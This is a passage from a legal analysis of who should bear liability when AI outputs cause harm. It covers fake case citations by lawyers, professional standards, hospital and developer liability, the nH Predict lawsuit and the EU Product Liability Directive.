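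Courts vary in how they divide blame between a lawyer and the firm. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes an American lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed made-up quotations from real cases. When he learned of the mistake, he deleted the quotation marks but did not correct the filing's errors about the cases. The court fined him $2,500 personally and spared the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. A British tribunal has been harder on supervisors. Under its guidance, reproduced by Derecho Artificial (2026), a supervisor who lets a junior colleague's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work. This seems right where the supervisor never looked at the work, but partners at a large firm can't reread every document, so its training and checking systems matter as well.

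### What the written rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024 applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because lawyers answer to state authorities. Robinson+Cole's *American Bar Association Issues Formal Opinion on Use of Generative AI Tools* lists competence, supervision and candour towards the court among the duties the opinion covers.

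Competence requires a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do, and some independent checking of its output. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not have to reread every contract in the full set. Supervision requires managers to set clear policies on AI use and see that staff are trained to follow them. Under the duty of candour, lawyers must check the citations and analysis in a filing and correct any errors. The lawyers in *Mata* refused to do this when challenged.

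The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) goes into more detail in its professional standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), which has bound members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. Matthew Lavy, one of the barristers who drafted the UK Legal Statement, was in the standard's working group.

The standard covers AI outputs with a "material impact" on a surveying service. One of its examples is a system that recommends which part of a building to investigate for a fault. A firm using such a system must first record that the impact is material and why. It must also assess in writing whether AI is the right tool, ask the supplier about matters such as the training data and known biases, and keep a risk register and review it at least every quarter. If the supplier won't answer, the firm must list the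 missing information as a risk.

When the system produces its recommendation, a named, qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise a written decision on whether it is reliable enough to use, and must accept responsibility for using it. The decision must state any assumptions, each concern about reliability and the reason for it, whether anything could reduce the concern, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. If the surveyor concludes that it is not, the firm must tell the client in writing.

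Under the standard, a written decision on every output would be excessive for automated or high-volume work, so firms must instead examine random samples at regular intervals. They remain accountable for each output. Sampling can show that a valuation tool overvalues houses with damp, for example, but will probably miss a single bad valuation.

The firm must tell clients in advance, in writing, when and why it will use AI. The terms of engagement must explain how clients can contest its use or seek redress, and whether they can opt out. On request, the firm must describe the type of system, its basic workings and limits, the checks made before using it, how the firm manages the risks, and its decisions about reliability. The firm can explain all of this without knowing why the software produced a particular figure, so the requirement is easier to satisfy than Berz's proposal for medicine.

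Surveyors may simply paste the same paragraph into every file, and the RICS standard sets no minimum accuracy for a tool. But it does create evidence of what the surveyor knew and thought at the time, which a court would otherwise have to reconstruct. RICS expects judges to take its standards into account, and Mishcon de Reya thinks this one will probably frame how courts assess liability.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the number of cases

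It is not yet known whether publicity about fake AI citations deters lawyers from submitting them. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, had once hoped that publicity about the first case would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, but now called that hope naive. In Britain, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had collected 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed entries by 28 October 2026.

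The number of cases Charlotin records worldwide each quarter has begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools, but some of the fall may also come from delays in recording cases. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May, and Robert's figures imply 1,841 by the end of June. At the second quarter's average rate, new rulings would explain only about half of that increase, which suggests that Charlotin added many older cases late. The counts for the latest quarters may also rise as he adds more.

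Even a real fall in cases would not show that sanctions work. One test would be to compare lawyers with people who represent themselves, since only the lawyers risk their licences. If lawyers' cases fell much faster while both groups used similar tools, that would be some evidence of deterrence. The overall total is a poor guide because self-represented people account for 64% of Lee's collection, against 18% for lawyers and law firms.

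### Cheap checks and impossible ones

The duty to verify works unusually well for citations because they are easy to check. Hicks describes a free service that shows whether a cited case exists, and a version for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. The result is normally conclusive, so a lawyer who files a fake case has no respectable defence. The lawyer also signs the document, so there is little doubt about who vouched for it.

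People don't always check, though, even when checking is easy. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. Lawyers, unlike scientific authors, usually have an opponent looking for mistakes, which probably matters as much to the success of the rule as how easy it is to check.

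Other AI outputs are harder to verify:

| AI output | Quickest useful check | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A legal citation | Look it up in a database | Whether the case supports the argument |
| A summary of a case | Read the case | Little, for a competent lawyer |
| A house valuation | Inspect the house and compare recent sales | What a buyer would actually pay |
| A brain scan marked clear | Read the images again or ask a colleague | Whether everyone missed a faint bleed |
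| A score for the risk of reoffending | Check the facts entered and the tool's past accuracy | Whether this person will reoffend |

The lawyers' rule works because lawyers can check the AI's answer against a database, not because they sign their work. Radiologists sign their reports too, but a radiologist who doubts the software has no database containing the right answer. If she looks again and her reading still differs from the software's, she has learned only that one of them is wrong. A further test may settle the question, but it takes time that a stroke patient may not have.

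A forecast is harder to check, because even the outcome may not show whether it was right. If a tool gives someone a 20% chance of reoffending and that person does reoffend, the score could still have been accurate, since one in five people with that score would be expected to reoffend. Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. A bank that refuses a loan because of a poor credit score will never learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

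These users therefore often couldn't meet a duty to verify the output like the one lawyers have under *Ayinde*. A court could still expect them to check the facts entered into the system, consider anything the system could not have taken into account, and give a reason for following or rejecting its advice. The RICS standard is a better model than the citation cases because it focuses on whether the surveyor had good grounds for relying on the output. But those grounds depend heavily on how the tool has performed across many cases, and a radiologist or loan officer may see only a small share of them. The hospital or bank is much better placed to collect those results.

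## The view that the organisation using the system should answer

Suppose a bleed detector misses 10% of bleeds in most patients, but 30% in patients scanned on one old machine. A radiologist who sees ten bleeds from that machine in a year should expect the software to miss three, but there is about a 15% chance that it will miss one or none, which would give her no reason to suspect a problem. A hospital that sees 200 bleeds from that machine should expect 60 misses instead of the usual 20, a difference that luck can't plausibly explain. If the hospital keeps count, it can replace the machine or stop using the software on those scans.

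The arguments for making the hospital answer include its control over the tool, the training and the workload, and its ability to spread the cost of insurance over all its patients. Doctors buy insurance too, but a doctor who pays for an error can do little except take more care next time, while a hospital can remove the cause. However, the hospital's insurance may not cover every loss. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI" exposure, where a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes losses from AI-assisted decisions.

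### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave supporters of this view their best-known phrase in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

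One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because an indicator light had gone out, but the light showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a signal to open. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. President Carter's commission of inquiry found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room. Operators at another plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer had made much the same mistake 18 months earlier, and nobody had given Three Mile Island clear new instructions. Even so, "operator error" became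 a common short explanation of the accident.

A radiologist could easily end up in the same position. If her hospital gives her too many scans to read and a detector that raises constant false alarms, she will eventually dismiss a correct flag. Her signature will be on the report, but the hospital's decisions about staffing and software will be recorded in committee minutes that the patient may never see.

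Elish's examples are a few famous accidents, so they show that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. They also don't show that the deployer in particular should answer. The manufacturer of the reactor had as much to do with the failure at Three Mile Island as the company running the plant, and a developer could be mainly responsible for a bad AI recommendation. The case for holding the deployer responsible also needs the argument about workload, training and local results.

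### Employer liability and its gap

Vicarious liability is the simplest legal way to hold the organisation liable, but it requires a careless employee and doesn't extend to software. If a junior radiologist carelessly clears a scan, the patient has a claim against the hospital. If the hospital gives that job to software, which makes the same mistake, and a senior radiologist reasonably relies on it, the patient loses that claim. An organisation could therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with software that is no safer.

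A claimant can also allege that the organisation itself was careless. According to Freshfields, the negligence will often lie in human decisions about how an AI system is designed, tested and deployed, more than in its output. A hospital that bought a detector without checking whether it worked on its own scanners would be an obvious target. American courts have accepted claims like this since *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which a young man lost part of his leg after a doctor set the broken leg badly and nurses failed to act on signs of poor circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court let the jury hold the hospital responsible for its own failures of nursing care and supervision. This route is particularly useful against American hospitals whose doctors are independent contractors.

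### Non-delegable duties

Neither route helps a patient when everyone was careful and the software was still wrong. The UK Legal Statement suggests that a non-delegable duty might help. Its examples, according to Mishcon de Reya, are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. The Statement says that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm it had to guard against, even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use.

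This would be a large step. The leading case on non-delegable duties, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable if the contractor's staff had been negligent. It gave five conditions for such a duty. The claimant must be especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant, must already be in the defendant's care, and must have no control over how the defendant performs its obligations. The defendant must have handed over a function that is part of its own duty, and the third party must have performed that function *negligently*.

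An NHS patient who has a brain scan easily meets the first three conditions. The last is harder to meet because software can't be negligent in the ordinary sense. A court could instead ask whether the reading would have been careless had a radiologist produced it. If so, the hospital failed to provide the standard of care it owed, and it shouldn't matter that a machine did the reading. That seems a fair extension of *Woodland*, since the patient had no say in whether a person or a program read the scan. But it would not cover a bleed so faint that a competent radiologist would also have missed it, because the duty in *Woodland* is to see that care is taken, not to guarantee a correct diagnosis. Until a court rules on this, NHS trusts can't be sure how far their duty extends.

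For an English hospital whose patient suffered harm because of the error, the position is roughly this:

| What happened | Liability for a careless employee | The hospital's own liability |
|---|---|---|
| An employed radiologist carelessly dismissed a correct flag | Yes | Also possible, if training or workload contributed |
| A careful radiologist relied on a false "nothing found" result | No | Probably, on the Legal Statement's reading, if a competent human would have seen the bleed |
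| The hospital carelessly kept AI results from the night staff, who read the scan as well as they could | No | Yes, in negligence |
| A careless radiologist worked for an outside contractor | Usually no | Probably, under a non-delegable duty |

Clyde & Co notes that a trust that pays the patient may recover the money from the developer, either through an indemnity in the purchase contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But the Act only helps if the developer is also liable to the patient. If nobody can prove that the developer was careless, the indemnity may be all the trust has, because product liability law probably doesn't cover pure software. A large trust can negotiate for an indemnity, but a small clinic usually has to accept the supplier's terms.

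### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, took up the question twice in autumn 2026. Its issue brief of 29 October divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the healthcare organisations that deploy clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the argument that nobody should expect physicians to prevent AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. Elish makes a similar point. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) gives the underlying principle that accountability should go to whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

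The brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Under these clauses, a customer promises to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. A law making vendors fully liable to patients could achieve little if hospitals and doctors had already agreed to cover the vendors' losses.

Two weeks later the AMA adopted a policy with more specific demands, Bettelheim reported. The AMA wants federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It says hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they *require* the use of a particular product. It also says AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations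 and performance data.

The AMA is right to worry about required use, because a doctor has very little control over the outcome when she must use a tool her employer chose and can't check the laboratory results it worked from. But the phrase "as intended" will cause problems, because vendors write the instructions, and a cautious vendor will say that a physician must verify every output. A doctor who misses the software's mistake might then lose the protection because she had not used the software as intended.

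Other authorities have not always agreed with the AMA. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline doctors, issued principles on the subject. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, criticised them for making the physician solely liable, and told Law360 that the association wanted shared liability. In the same article, the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen expressed surprise at the boards' emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly. Even a speaker on one of the AMA's own panels said that physicians using AI "should understand they are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", as Medical Economics reported in *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*.

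### Hospitals, vendors and patients

Hospitals would like developers to take much of the responsibility. Bettelheim reports that they generally support making developers and vendors monitor how the systems perform, because customers have difficulty identifying flaws in opaque software. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating AI devices that generate content, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both positions concern regulation, but they suggest how each group would respond to the AMA.

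Brian Anderson runs the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group with members from healthcare and technology. He told Tanner that health systems and the leading AI companies were in a "standoff" over who would control and be responsible for AI agents. Anderson said that, for now, the health system is responsible. Utah, however, was considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has taken out malpractice insurance.

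Each party to this argument would save money if its view prevailed. The AMA's members would face fewer lawsuits, hospitals would pay less for monitoring, and device makers would avoid new obligations. Those interests don't make any of them wrong, and the opacity that hospitals complain about is a real weakness in the case for deployer liability, because a hospital can count a model's misses but may be unable to fix the model.

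Patients' interests differ from all of these. They need someone who can pay, and they need to establish liability without working out how three organisations divided the job. The AMA's plan could leave them worse off if legislators adopted only part of it. A doctor might choose to use a tool, use it as intended and be misled. The policy would protect the doctor, and the hospital hadn't required the tool. The AMA would have the patient claim against the manufacturer or vendor, but compulsory insurance pays out only when the law makes the insured company liable. From the patient's point of view, protection for doctors should come with an equally firm rule that someone else pays.

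### The nH Predict lawsuit

So far the deployer has been a well-meaning hospital that could do better, but the lawsuit over nH Predict is about an organisation that allegedly profited from its staff's reliance on the system. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the government's health insurance for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which projects how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

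The families of two deceased members sued in 2023, after an investigation by the news site STAT. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, they allege that the tool overrode physicians' decisions and that the insurer wrongfully denied care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays STAT's claim that internal documents set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days. That would have left less than five hours' leeway on a 20-day projection if the goal applied to each patient, but if it applied to an average, employees could have departed from individual projections as long as the differences cancelled out.

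UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. A spokesperson for its Optum division said the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the state-law claims because federal law overrode them, but let the contract claims continue. The insurer's coverage documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, so the question is whether the company kept that promise. The patients have named only companies as defendants, and because the remaining claims are about contract, they do not have to prove that any particular employee was careless.

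The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota on 9 March, gives the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence that would settle whether staff were free to disagree with the tool. UnitedHealth must produce documents dating back to November 2017 on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who recommended care. It must also hand over records from its AI review board and any projected savings on this type of care, but not the source code. This emphasis seems right, because a harmless program becomes dangerous if employees lose their bonuses for departing from it.

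None of this is a finding against UnitedHealth. The order cites a Senate investigation, which reported that the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The figure is consistent with the allegations, but it doesn't show which denials were wrong or whether managers had pressured anyone. The court expressly deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

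In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The court had not yet held a trial or ruled on the central allegation.

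The case is also limited as a precedent for hospitals because UnitedHealth owns the company that developed the tool. The court therefore won't have to divide responsibility between a deployer and an independent developer.

### Two Californian rules

California has legislated on both insurers' promises that humans make the decisions and the excuse that the software acted alone. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The plan or insurer must also ensure that the tool doesn't rely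 solely on group data, and must periodically review its performance.

These duties fall on the organisation, which is sensible because an individual reviewer can't redesign the process. But the statute sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many cases one doctor may handle. A regulator would have to check more than the signature to find out whether the doctor had really considered the patient. The law also probably wouldn't have helped the plaintiffs in the nH Predict case, even in California, because federal rules override most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

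Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, applies much more widely. Someone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A hospital therefore can't avoid liability by saying that the software acted on its own, but it can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that another person or company was at fault.

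The bill removes a defence but doesn't create a new ground for liability. A patient suing for negligence still has to prove that the hospital was careless, so the bill doesn't resolve the case of the careful radiologist and the wrong software. It would change little in England, because the taskforce has already concluded that an AI system can't be liable in anyone's place.

### Careless individuals

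One objection to making the organisation pay is that it lets careless people avoid responsibility. A radiologist who approves every AI result without opening the images has done something seriously wrong, and it would be odd to blame that on the hospital's procurement.

Vicarious liability doesn't have this effect in law. The careless employee remains liable alongside the employer, and the patient usually pursues the employer because it has more money. In practice, NHS trusts already cover negligence by the doctors they employ and don't normally try to recover the money from them. NHS doctors mostly have to fear an investigation by their employer or the General Medical Council, and organisational liability doesn't prevent either.

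The objection has more force against the AMA's proposal, which would remove the physician's liability in the cases it covers. The outcome again depends on what "as intended" means. A radiologist who never opens the images would be protected if it means only that she used an approved tool for its approved purpose, but not if it includes a reasonable check. A legislature could avoid the problem by writing the duty to check into the statute and defining it by what a competent doctor could do in the time available, rather than leaving it to the vendor's manual or the hospital's targets.

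It is therefore reasonable for the organisation to compensate the patient and for a professional regulator to deal with personal carelessness. This arrangement works best for large employers. A dentist who owns a small practice and subscribes to a diagnostic tool is both user and deployer. With only a few hundred patients, she can't detect a pattern of errors any better than the radiologist with her ten bleeds, and she has little power to negotiate an indemnity.

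## The view that the developer should answer

The company that sold the dentist her software may have thousands of other customers, so it has a better chance of noticing a pattern of errors than she does. It also has the test results and customers' complaints. Only the company can retrain the model, and one update corrects a fault for every customer.

The developer also earns money from every use, so it can build the cost of injuries into the price. Suppose a bleed detector reads five million scans a year and its faults cause ten injuries a year, costing €1 million each. A charge of €2 a scan would cover them. A hospital that reads 50,000 scans a year would expect one such injury every ten years, which is too few to learn from, and would then face a €1 million bill.

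Developers can often use contracts to avoid these costs. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks.

The argument is weakest on what developers know and control. A developer knows how its tool performed in testing, but it learns about errors in use only if hospitals report which scans turned out to show a bleed. It also has no control over a hospital's scanners or workload. The case for making the developer answer is therefore much stronger when the fault lies in the model than when it lies in how a hospital uses the model.

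### What the EU's Product Liability Directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, comes closest to putting this view into law. It imposes strict liability and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction fixed in May. A detector that a hospital bought in 2025 remains covered by the 1985 directive, unless a later update or the system's own continued learning changes it substantially.

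The new directive counts software as a product. According to its preamble, this covers software that runs in the cloud or on a customer's own machines, and AI providers should be treated as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

Developers can argue, however, that an AI recommendation is information, which is not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. This argument seems weak for a bleed detector, because analysing scans is the software's whole function. It is more plausible for a general chatbot that repeats a wrong dose from a website.

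A patient can sue the manufacturer and also the maker of a defective component, such as the general-purpose model inside a diagnostic tool. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable too. A distributor is liable only if no such company in the EU can be identified and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

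A hospital can count as a manufacturer if it develops a detector for its own use, or if it substantially modifies one without the manufacturer's consent and puts it into service. Public funding does not necessarily exempt the hospital, because the preamble treats products made for a publicly funded service as commercial.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. It excludes pure financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination. A patient who suffers brain damage therefore qualifies, but a loan applicant with a wrong credit score doesn't, and neither does a client whose lawyer loses a case by citing an invented precedent. The directive doesn't change the developer's liability for most decisions in banking, law and government.

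### When an AI mistake is a defect

Even in medicine, the directive would probably not help the patient in the scan case. The software's flag was correct, so he would struggle to show a defect. He might argue that radiologists had learned to ignore the tool because of its constant false alarms, but he would need evidence about many other scans.

The developer faces a greater risk of liability if the software wrongly clears the scan and the radiologist agrees. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the expectations of the public at large, given the product's design, instructions and foreseeable use. If the very purpose of the product is to prevent damage, they also consider any failure to prevent it. The text published by the Council of the EU gives a smoke alarm as an example, and software that detects bleeds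 seems similar.

But suppose the detector misses 10% of bleeds, just as the developer had published. The directive doesn't settle whether one of those misses is a defect. Two English cases under the 1985 directive, which has a similar test, suggest different answers. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that a small share of donated blood carried the infection, but the public did not. The judge held that infected blood was defective even if no one could have avoided the risk. *Gee v DePuy* (2018) concerned metal hip implants that shed debris and injured some patients. The judge held that a hip's natural tendency to fail was not a defect in itself. The claimants had to show that this implant was less safe than people were entitled to expect, and they couldn't.

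The hip case looks like the better guide. An infected bag of blood was different from the other bags, but every copy of the detector is the same, and this one missed the bleed while working as designed. If a single miss within the published miss rate made a detector defective, any imperfect detector would be defective, including one far more accurate than radiologists.

The patient would therefore need to show something more, for example that the bleed was so large that no competent radiologist would miss it, or that a 10% miss rate is poor for this kind of tool. A better competing product doesn't prove a defect by itself. If the detector misses 30% of bleeds on one old type of scanner and the developer disclosed only the 10% average, a patient scanned on that type has a good claim. Others could benefit from that claim, because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same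 series as one already proven defective.

Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, argues that AI does not fit the traditional test. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), the test was made for products in a static condition, while AI products exhibit "behavior". She proposes a new category of "risk management defects". If courts asked how well the developer had handled known risks, published error rates would be easier to judge, but the question would begin to resemble a negligence inquiry.

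### Disclosure and presumptions

A patient usually cannot know how a detector performs on one type of scanner. Under the directive, if he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. But the order can cover new documents that the developer must compile from its existing evidence, so a developer could have to sort its errors by scanner even if it had never done so.

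The directive also tells courts to presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose the required evidence | A defect | It withholds its test results for one scanner |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The software keeps no record of its operation where the law requires one |
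| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | A defect | The software attaches another patient's result to the scan |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | A causal link | A detector that fails on one type of scanner misses a bleed there |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the model cleared the scan |

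The developer can rebut any of these. The last one matters most for AI, because the preamble lists machine learning as an example of complexity that can make proof too difficult. The patient doesn't have to explain how the system works, but he still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This helps him considerably in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability.

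The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so a developer that never tested its detector on old scanners can't rely on its own ignorance. It also can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale if an update it supplied caused the defect.

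### Warnings and the radiologist's own mistake

If the detector's manual tells doctors to use their clinical judgment, that general instruction should give the developer little protection. Under the directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and a developer can easily foresee that a busy radiologist will sometimes accept a result too quickly.

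A specific warning, however, affects what anyone is entitled to expect from the detector. If the developer warns in the manual that the detector does not work reliably with a certain scanner, a patient scanned on that machine might have a better claim against the hospital for ignoring the warning.

If a defect and someone else's mistake, such as the radiologist's carelessness, together cause the injury, the developer is liable to the patient for all of it, although national law may let it recover a share from the hospital. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone for whom the patient is responsible, can reduce the compensation. The developer can't limit the patient's rights by contract either. An indemnity from the hospital may still decide who ultimately pays, but it doesn't affect the patient's claim against the developer.

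Under the directive, the developer can't use the presence of a human decision-maker as an excuse, unless that person's decision means the defect made no difference. For example, a radiologist might have finished her report before the AI result arrived. This rule is the clearest difference between the directive and the view that the professional should answer.

### Which countries have adopted the directive

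EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By June only Hungary had done so, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Jones Day counted ten more countries with published drafts. Faegre Drinker thought Germany was on track but saw no significant progress in 13 countries, including France and Spain.

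Delay matters because a directive generally doesn't let a patient sue a private company until national law has changed. If a country misses the deadline, the patient would have to rely on existing law or seek compensation from the state for failing to act. Courts must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ, even though the directive mostly forbids stricter or weaker rules. Finland plans to omit the defence for undiscoverable defects, as the directive allows. The Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the last presumption in the table, so ordinary difficulty might be enough to trigger it. Developers could fairly object that the directive doesn't permit dropping the word.

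### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved the defendant's fault and showed that an AI system's output had led to the harm, courts could also have presumed that the fault had caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

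The withdrawal matters most for people whom the Product Liability Directive doesn't protect. A loan applicant who loses money because of a carelessly produced credit score must rely on national negligence, discrimination or data protection law, without the help with evidence that the withdrawn proposal would have given. The same is true of people with claims against deployers, because deployers usually aren't manufacturers.

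Even if the proposal had become law, though, it would probably have given little help to a patient whose radiologist relied on a false "nothing found" result from AI software. The Commission wrote in the preamble that there was no need to cover harm that followed from a human decision when the AI system had only supplied information or advice. It reasoned that such harm could be traced to a human act, so causation would be no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That was too optimistic, because a patient may have to show what the radiologist would have done without the software's advice.

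### Sampson v. HeartWise and American law

American law gives more weight to the doctor's role, as the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023) illustrates. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic for heart tests because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic sent the measurements to the company HeartWise, whose staff entered them into its software. The software's report classed an ultrasound measurement of his heart as normal and, according to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later from a different congenital heart condition.

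His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its doctors. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, a tool whose results doctors interpret, and pointed to its licence agreement, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court upheld judgment for HeartWise on the negligence claim, partly because the agreement left interpreting scans, diagnosing patients and deciding on referrals to the doctors.

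That does not mean a licence can always protect a developer. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software, but the widow had not alleged or proved an error in either. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old man through a programme designed for people in their fifties. The case was also not a strict product liability claim, and it concerned software with fixed protocols, not a modern AI system.

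The court did, however, revive the fraud claim against HeartWise. The company's brochure promised that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and the court found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Sampson had relied on the company's claims. A developer that markets its tool as a source of answers may therefore be liable for that marketing even when the licence leaves every decision to a doctor.

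Makers of medical products also benefit from the learned intermediary doctrine. The manufacturer of a prescription drug or device normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risks for each patient. If the manufacturer warned the doctor adequately, the patient can't sue it for failing to warn the patient directly. If the warning was inadequate, the patient usually has to show that a better one would have changed what the doctor did. The doctrine doesn't generally protect a manufacturer whose product was badly designed.

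Under this doctrine, a developer that told radiologists about poor results on old scanners would be in a much stronger position than one that published only average results. That advantage makes sense if the radiologist can act on the information. It is harder to justify if the warning went to a purchasing committee and she never saw it, or if the developer warned only that the software can make mistakes.

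A patient who sues for a design defect may first have to persuade the court that software is a product. American courts decide that question case by case, and Legal Theory Blog cites Duffourc's example of an online gambling application that counted as a product in one state but not in another.

### Software as a product in England

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products in Great Britain, but it defines a product as goods or electricity. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a contract case, a Court of Appeal judge said that a disk containing a program counted as goods but the program itself did not. On that reasoning, a patient injured by faulty software might have a strict liability claim if the software came built into a scanner, but not if the hospital had downloaded it, even though the injury would be the same.

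The Law Commission is reviewing the Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) noted concern among specialist lawyers, industry and consumer groups, and insurers that the regime needed reform. In October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes to include software and AI systems in the regime, however they are supplied. It would also create a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, and would keep the existing defences but update them.

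The final report is due in late 2027, so Parliament is unlikely to change the law before 2028. Until then, a patient in England who wants compensation from the maker of a downloaded detector will probably have to prove negligence. Northern Ireland is due to implement the EU directive, according to Faegre Drinker, although it had made no significant progress by June. The directive may give patients there a claim that patients in England lack.

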